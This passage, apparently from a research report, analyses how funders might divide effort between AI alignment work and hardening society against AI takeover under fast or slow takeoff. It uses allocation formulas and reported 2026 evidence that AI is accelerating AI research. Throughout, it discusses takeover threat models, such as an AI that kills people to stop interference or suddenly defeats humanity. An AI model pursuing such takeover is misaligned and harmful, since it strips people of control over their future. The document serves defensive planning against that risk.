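*p = c × g × e*

Here *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves *p*, so they advise planners to compare how many times they could halve each one, rather than how many percentage points they could cut from it.

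In a single world, counting halvings gives the same answer as comparing α and β. With the invented numbers, a unit of hardening would halve the slow-world risk 2.2 times, and a unit of alignment work would halve it 0.7 times. In the fast world, hardening would halve the risk 0.07 times and alignment work 1.2 times.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would also leave out a layer that is almost certain to fail and very hard to improve. A catastrophe caused by a large asteroid, for example, would probably be global, and there may be little anyone can do to contain it. They would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. The same reasoning favours alignment over hardening in a fast takeoff if β is close to zero.

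Their main recommendation, however, is usually to fund all three layers, because the best opportunities in one layer run out and another layer then becomes equally good value. They add that defence in depth tends to be best only if the total budget is fairly large. A larger budget also favours a mix in the allocation model, though there the reason to mix is uncertainty about the world. With a tenth of the effort, a mix is best only if the odds of a fast takeoff are between about 14% and 16%. With twice the effort, the range widens to between 1% and 25%.

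In Jones's simulations, the best level of spending on AI risk averages more than 8% of national income, and he told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". If he is right, concentrating today's smaller budget may make more sense than the case for a large, balanced portfolio suggests.

The two models also differ in how they treat uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues analyse one threat at a time. They say it would be straightforward to add several, each with its own *c*, *g* and *e*, but leave this for later work. The two-world model does this by treating fast and slow takeoff as separate threats. Averaging across the two worlds instead can give the wrong division of effort. At 10% odds of a fast takeoff, hardening averages about 2.0 halvings per unit and alignment about 0.8, so a planner who compared these averages would give everything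 to hardening. The best share for alignment is 53%, because so much of the risk is in the less likely world.

Like RAND's study, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' framework concerns extinction, so some of its resilience measures, such as self-sufficient shelters, would do little against takeover. They do discuss an AI that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering, and they classify it as a threat that grows in a few large steps, which leaves few chances to respond. But blocking even one of those steps could be extremely valuable, which supports narrowly targeted hardening such as securing the update systems of robots.

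They also recommend work on underlying causes that weaken every layer, such as bad global governance. A fast takeoff is such a cause here, so a planner might try to make one less likely. With 10% odds of a fast takeoff and the best split, the remaining risk is 36.4% in the fast world and 3.0% in the slow one. Lowering the odds to 8% would reduce total risk by about 0.67 percentage points, more than the planner gains by switching from all alignment to the best split. This comparison leaves out the effort needed to lower the odds.

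### Testing the assumptions

The formula leaves out several things that could change the best division of effort. The table shows the best share for alignment in the original case and after each of four changes, made separately.

| Change | 5% odds | 10% odds | 20% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 53% | 99% |
| Returns diminish within each defence | 40% | 57% | 74% |
| No effort can remove half of the fast-world risk | 0% | 13% | 60% |
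| Hardening also buys time for alignment in a fast takeoff | 0% | 11% | 66% |
| Other people will halve the slow-world risk | 50% | 93% | 100% |

The original formula assumes that every hour of alignment work removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. In practice, researchers probably try the most promising ideas first. One way to represent this is to replace *x* and *1 − x* with their square roots, so that quadrupling the effort on a defence only doubles its effect. Gan makes a similar assumption about half of a laboratory's safety learning and assumes that the other half needs no dedicated computing power. Doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% then raises learning by only about a fifth.

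If returns grow with the square root of effort, the best share changes much less with the odds. Effort should be split even when the type of takeoff is certain, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would expect. Alignment's best share is then *α² / (α² + β²)*, which is 10% for a slow takeoff and 99.6% for a fast one. Small budgets should be split too, because the first few hours on either defence are so productive. The earlier lesson still holds, but less strongly. If α is only 0.05 in the fast world, hardening should still get 82% of the effort when the odds of a fast takeoff are 20%.

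Jones's assumption that spending cannot remove some of the risk (half of it, in his baseline) has a larger effect. Suppose that in half of the risk from a fast takeoff, an AI would take over whatever anyone did. That half still counts towards the chance of takeover but gives no reason to prefer one defence over the other. Under this assumption, alignment's share falls by 40 percentage points at 10% odds of a fast takeoff. A forecaster who becomes more pessimistic about fast takeoffs might therefore have reason to put less effort into preparing for them, if the pessimism is about outcomes that nobody can change.

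### Hardening that helps alignment

The formula treats each defence's effect as separate, but hardening can also help alignment by delaying an attack. In the earlier example, a year's delay let researchers remove a quarter of the risk, which is equivalent to adding 0.29 to β. If a unit of hardening caused the same delay in a fast takeoff, β for that case would rise from 0.05 to about 0.34. Alignment work would still be more than twice as effective as hardening there, but its best share of effort at 10% odds of a fast takeoff would fall from 53% to 11%.

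Alignment can also help hardening. An aligned AI could find software flaws, design vaccines and run defences that people would not trust an unaligned one to run. This would raise α, perhaps in both worlds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out such interactions but note that they can also be harmful. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. Similarly, strict limits on computing power might delay a takeover attempt but also restrict alignment researchers' experiments.

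### What everyone else is doing

Few planners control all the spending. Suppose the odds of a fast takeoff are 10% and others have already spent one unit. If they spent it all on alignment, a small amount spent on hardening would reduce risk about 1.6 times as much as the same amount spent on alignment. If they spent it all on hardening, alignment would reduce risk about 1.9 times as much as hardening. A small funder should therefore usually put everything into whichever defence others have neglected, even when the best split for society is nearly equal.

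Future spending matters too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for worlds where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for worlds where it arrives in the following 50. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total effort, so that a unit of work is worth less if many other people will also contribute. The comparison is then:

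*value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if AI is late / total work if AI is early)*

A few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the factors for comparing early AI with late AI. Their median estimates were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for the relevance of today's work, and 10 for the total work. The product of these factors implied that work for early AI was about three times as valuable as work for late AI, although early AI seemed much less likely. Under a second model, in which work today attracts more people later, work for late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt warned that the result depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

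His scenarios differ in when AI arrives, but similar reasoning applies to how fast it takes off. A slow takeoff would probably frighten many people into working on both alignment and hardening while it was still under way. If they halved the risk in a slow takeoff, the best share of today's effort to spend on alignment, at 10% odds of a fast takeoff, would rise from 53% to 93%, because today's planner could leave more of the hardening to them. This assumes they would have time to install what they design, so the argument is weaker against starting projects that take a long time, such as replacing insecure software, than against work that people could do just as well later.

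### Choosing without trusting the odds

A planner who has no confidence in any single probability of a fast takeoff could look for a split that is never far from the best. Suppose the odds could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Giving everything to hardening could leave the takeover risk up to 3.3 percentage points higher than the best split for the true odds would. Giving everything to alignment could leave it up to 1.5 points higher. Giving 62% to alignment and the rest to hardening would never leave it more than about half a point higher.

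Economists call this rule minimax regret. It can justify diversifying even for someone who doesn't mind variance, because it limits the loss from using the wrong odds. Gan applies the rule to a regulator who must choose a fixed division of a laboratory's computing power before knowing how well safety research works. Among the divisions he tests, committing early loses little unless the safety work also speeds up AI capabilities. In the takeover case, alignment work that speeds up capabilities could also be riskier than it appears, because faster progress might raise the odds of a fast takeoff.

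## Which takeoff odds should a funder use, and where would its effort count most?

A funder should probably plan for a 20–50% chance of a fast takeoff. This range is a judgement, because nobody has measured the main quantities it depends on, but evidence from late 2026 makes odds of 5% or 10% hard to defend. The funder should then look for the scenarios where its effort would change the outcome most, weighted by how likely each one is. These may not be the most likely or the most dangerous scenarios.

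### Arrival dates and takeoff speed

Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some milestone. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that he had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, the group added evidence on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, and its dates moved only slightly earlier.

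The group published another update in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with its forecast for 2027. He gives a little under a 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will appear that year.

A funder can't infer a fast takeoff from an early date like 2027 alone. AI could match human experts in 2028 and take five more years to far surpass them, or match them in 2040 and take six months. Timing and speed are still related, because the automation that helps AI match experts sooner could also shorten the time it takes to far surpass them.

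### What would make a software-driven takeoff fast

In a software-driven takeoff, AI improves the algorithms used to train AI, and the better AI then finds further improvements. The length of the takeoff depends mainly on how much automation speeds up research at the start, whether each improvement makes the next one take less time or more, and how far software can improve.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse the second of these. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stayed the same, and derive this condition:

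*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1*

They estimate the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency has taken twice the effort. They put the last term at about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Over 4.5 points, that roughly doubles the effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

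The following table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, about a thousandfold gain, would take under these estimates. At the recent rate, they would take a little over six years. The starting speeds are invented, and the calculation assumes that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress.

| Gain in research effort per index point | Time for each doubling | Total time if research starts at twice the recent pace | Total time if it starts at five times the recent pace |
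|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 36% longer than the one before | 18 years | 7 years |
| About 15% | The same as the one before | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 25% | 27% shorter than the one before | 1.1 years | 5 months |

Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore different from a fast takeoff. In the bottom row, progress keeps accelerating at either starting speed, but only the faster start completes all ten doublings in less than a year. In the top row, progress slows even though research begins much faster than before.

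The size of a takeoff also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. If it could improve only eightfold, the fastest case in the table would end after about three and a half months, with less than two years' worth of progress at the recent rate. Estimates of this limit are especially speculative because they rest largely on interviews in which people guess how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. A wider range of guesses would give more weight to very large takeoffs and to ones that soon stop.

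Other shortages could interrupt the loop. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and some improvements work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may accelerate first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become formidable at hacking before it could run factories or an army, and hardening would have a better chance against such an attacker.

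### Evidence on the strength of the loop

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only part of what research requires.

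They also think the return is rising. In a research note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of them write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They consider the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

Anthropic's own figures changed quickly. In August 2026, AI systems did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Overall progress had not clearly doubled in pace by then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

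METR reached a higher estimate in November, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its researchers saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

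Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to keep a "roadmap" from other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

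Another figure from the investigation is more relevant to the 15% threshold. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling were accurate and applied to research as a whole, it would pass the threshold only if the newer model scored less than five points above Mythos 5. But the reports are informal, and a 12-fold gain in personal productivity is hard to reconcile with progress only twice as fast unless something else is limiting research.

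### Two readings of the same year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had said only that it might "imminently" cross it. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Christiano, whose doubts about decisive advantages are described above, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*.

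Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations depend on benchmarks that are much tidier than real work. He points to OpenAI's records of the tasks its staff give to AI, in which the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. Another objection comes from *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, in which Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress now costs more than the last, which suggests that good ideas are becoming harder to find.

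Both readings could be right about what they measure, because AI may be improving twice as fast on well-defined tasks while its ability to do messy work grows more slowly. Naam's evidence counts against a takeoff that is already under way, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could handle messy work too.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study, done before the acceleration, in which participants estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Tripling that growth would make a fast takeoff more likely, though it is not the same thing. Anthropic's apparent near-doubling within a year should raise those estimates.

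A funder can turn this into a number by estimating each step separately. It might give even odds that the loop becomes self-sustaining once AI can do all of AI research. If it thought a takeoff of less than a year had a 60% chance in that case and a 10% chance otherwise, it should use overall odds of 35%. Someone persuaded by Naam could lower the odds of a self-sustaining loop to 20% and still get overall odds of 20%. Overall odds of 5% would require near-certainty that the loop won't sustain itself, which the evidence doesn't support.

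These odds also depend on what people decide. An agreement to slow development or local opposition to data centres could turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. Cunningham and colleagues say local opposition has already stopped $85 billion of data centre projects in three years.

### Multiplying likelihood by leverage

The value of effort aimed at a scenario is the product of two things: how likely the scenario is, and how much good the effort would do if it happened. The second is sometimes called leverage. For work against takeover, leverage can itself be split in two:

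*leverage = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover*

The second factor matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if something else, such as a war or a dictatorship, then deprives humanity of most of what it could have had.

Two researchers used this reasoning to compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They multiplied their guesses of the chances that humanity would avoid extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes, put people with good enough values in charge, and reflect on those values wisely. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, one researcher got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068.

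On these guesses, the future without a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. This comparison doesn't yet account for how likely each date is relative to the other.

Part of the difference comes from guesses about which country might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The country would be using AI that obeyed it, so this danger differs from an AI gaining such an advantage for itself. One researcher put the chance for the United States at 85% if automation comes in 2027, 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045, and the chance for China at 10%, 30% and 50%. The other thought the chance that any country would gain such an advantage fell from 90% to 75% to 60% over the same dates. Both called their numbers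 rough, and a funder who judged the two governments differently could get different ratios.

### From dates to speeds

Some of this reasoning applies to takeoff speed, but some of it is only about dates.

| Consideration | Does it apply to takeoff speed? |
|---|---|
| Leverage is risk reduction multiplied by the value of the future | Yes, for any set of scenarios |
| Institutions cope better if they have more warning | Yes, and speed is the main reason |
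| A small group finds it harder to seize power when AI improves gradually | Yes |
| Money, staff and knowledge grow over the years before automation | No, because a fast takeoff can come late |
| China may catch up in chips and AI | Mostly no, because this depends on the date |
| Language models may be unusually easy to align | Mostly no, because an early takeoff that starts from them could be fast or slow |
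| Funders can hire trustworthy AI workers during the takeoff | Yes, because a slow one gives them longer to do so |

The 29% and 54% therefore don't transfer directly to a comparison of fast and slow takeoff, but they show how much the second factor could matter. The earlier allocation model assumed that preventing a takeover is equally valuable in every world. If it were worth 29% more after a slow takeoff than after a fast one, and the odds of a fast takeoff were 20%, alignment's best share of effort would fall from 99% to 85%. If it were worth 54% more, the share would fall to 75%.

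The two researchers thought funders should focus on scenarios where automation comes nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, funders could build new organisations and later pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. The two thought that well-informed researchers and policymakers who could start immediately should focus on early automation, because their work could make more difference there and the field would be short of talent.

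During a slow takeoff, a funder can wait to see which defences work and then pay to expand them, but during a fast one, most of its unspent money might achieve nothing. To prepare for a fast takeoff, it would have to spend beforehand on things like training researchers, filling stockpiles and reserving computing power for safety work. If few good projects can use the money now, the funder is better off saving what it can't spend well for a slow takeoff, even if a fast one is quite likely.

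### Who else would do the work

How much difference a funder makes also depends on what others would do anyway. In a very fast takeoff, the danger might never look much more obvious than it did beforehand. In that case, people who were already worried would do most of the relevant alignment research, and probably nobody else would do the work they left unfinished.

In a slow takeoff, AI that was powerful but not yet able to take over would cause problems, and the companies selling it would have commercial reasons to fix them. They would try simple versions of many alignment techniques anyway, such as using one model to help evaluate another. The minority worried about AI risk would do more good by working out which problems those companies would miss. To choose projects, they would have to predict what businesses and governments would notice, as well as consider the technical questions.

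There are good reasons not to leave too much to industry. Companies have a much stronger incentive to fix faults that customers notice than faults nobody notices. A social network, for instance, will adjust a news feed that annoys its users, but each user may be content inside an echo chamber. If training hides problems instead of solving them, even a slow takeoff might not make the danger obvious. Many small patches might also make one product behave well without anyone learning how to align the next one.

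Adding people can't speed up some kinds of research. If a solution takes six years to find and the takeoff lasts five, starting when the takeoff begins is too late. New ideas can also take decades to become widely accepted. So even a funder who was certain of a slow takeoff would have reasons to support basic alignment work now.

The same reasoning applies to hardening, but it may not apply to all of it. In a slow takeoff, governments and companies will probably pay to patch software and stop ordinary criminals, because they will keep suffering attacks. They are less likely to pay for protection against something that has never happened. Air filters for a worst-case pandemic, or robots that their own manufacturer's AI cannot hijack, may remain neglected whether takeoff is slow or fast.

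### Betting on the worlds where success is possible

If nothing could be done in some worlds, ignoring them and planning for the rest seems sensible up to a point, because risk that nobody can remove doesn't affect which plan is best, as in the allocation model.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare three projects, each of which helps in only one kind of world. In the last row, the future is worth 30% more after a slow takeoff than after a fast one.

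| | Project for a slow takeoff | Project for a fast takeoff with a contest | Project for a fast takeoff with a sudden defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of that world | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Cut in takeover risk there, in percentage points | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Average cut over all worlds | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Average value, counting the future's worth | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The project for a contest reduces risk more on average than the project for the likeliest world. Work on the most dangerous world, a sudden defeat, doesn't rank first either, because so little can be done about it. The two leading projects are so close that a modest difference in how good the future would be reverses their order. Since the estimates are this rough, a funder might reasonably support both.

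If the funder mistakes "we can only succeed if there is a contest" for "there will be a contest", it will count the whole 35% chance of a fast takeoff as the chance of a contest and overvalue that project by 75%. It might also neglect work that could turn a sudden defeat into a contest, such as helping several developers keep pace with one another.

Relying on convenient assumptions is much riskier when a plan needs several of them. The two-point cut might depend on a rival developer having an aligned AI, on the attacker needing two years to build its robots, and on governments acting within months. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of holding, all three hold one time in eight, and the project's average cut falls from 0.40 points to 0.05. The slow-takeoff project's average cut would then be more than six times as large. The assumptions may well tend to hold together, which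 would improve those odds, but a very fast takeoff makes several of them less likely at once.

As a precaution, a funder can list what each project needs to be true and estimate the chance that all of it holds before comparing the projects' benefits. Mowshowitz uses a simpler test for dates. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than people may have, or if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback. The same test works for takeoff speed, so a funder that favours fast-takeoff work shouldn't leave its grantees with nothing useful to do if progress turns out to be slow.

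### Observations that should change the split

Some findings would change the odds of a fast takeoff. Others would change how much alignment or hardening work achieves, and could matter more.

| Observation | How a funder should respond |
|---|---|
| A trial in which researchers receive different models at random finds that one more index point raises their output by 15% or more | Raise the odds of a fast takeoff |
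| Capability keeps accelerating while growth in computing power and staff stays steady | Raise the odds |
| AI does more of the research, but progress slows because experiments are short of computing power | Lower the odds |
| Weaker models reliably align much stronger ones, including on faults that are hard to measure | Move money to alignment, especially for a fast takeoff |
| Defenders with slightly weaker AI hold off attackers in realistic tests | Move money to hardening |
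| Several developers stay within three months of each other, and at least one has an AI that outsiders can show to be trustworthy | Move money to hardening, because a contest is more likely |
| Governments or companies begin to pay for one defence on a large scale | Move money to the other, or to the parts they leave out |

AI companies could supply much of the evidence in the first three rows. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace.

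How far an observation should move a funder's estimate depends on how much more likely it is before a fast takeoff than before a slow one. Suppose a funder starts with a 25% probability of a fast takeoff, or odds of 1 to 3, and sees something twice as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one. The odds double to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. In the version of the allocation model where half of all fast takeoffs lead to a contest, and hardening is as useful in a contest as in a slow takeoff, this would raise alignment's best share from about 45% to about 67%. If every fast takeoff led to a sudden defeat, alignment's best share would already be 100% at the 25% estimate, so the observation would not change the allocation.
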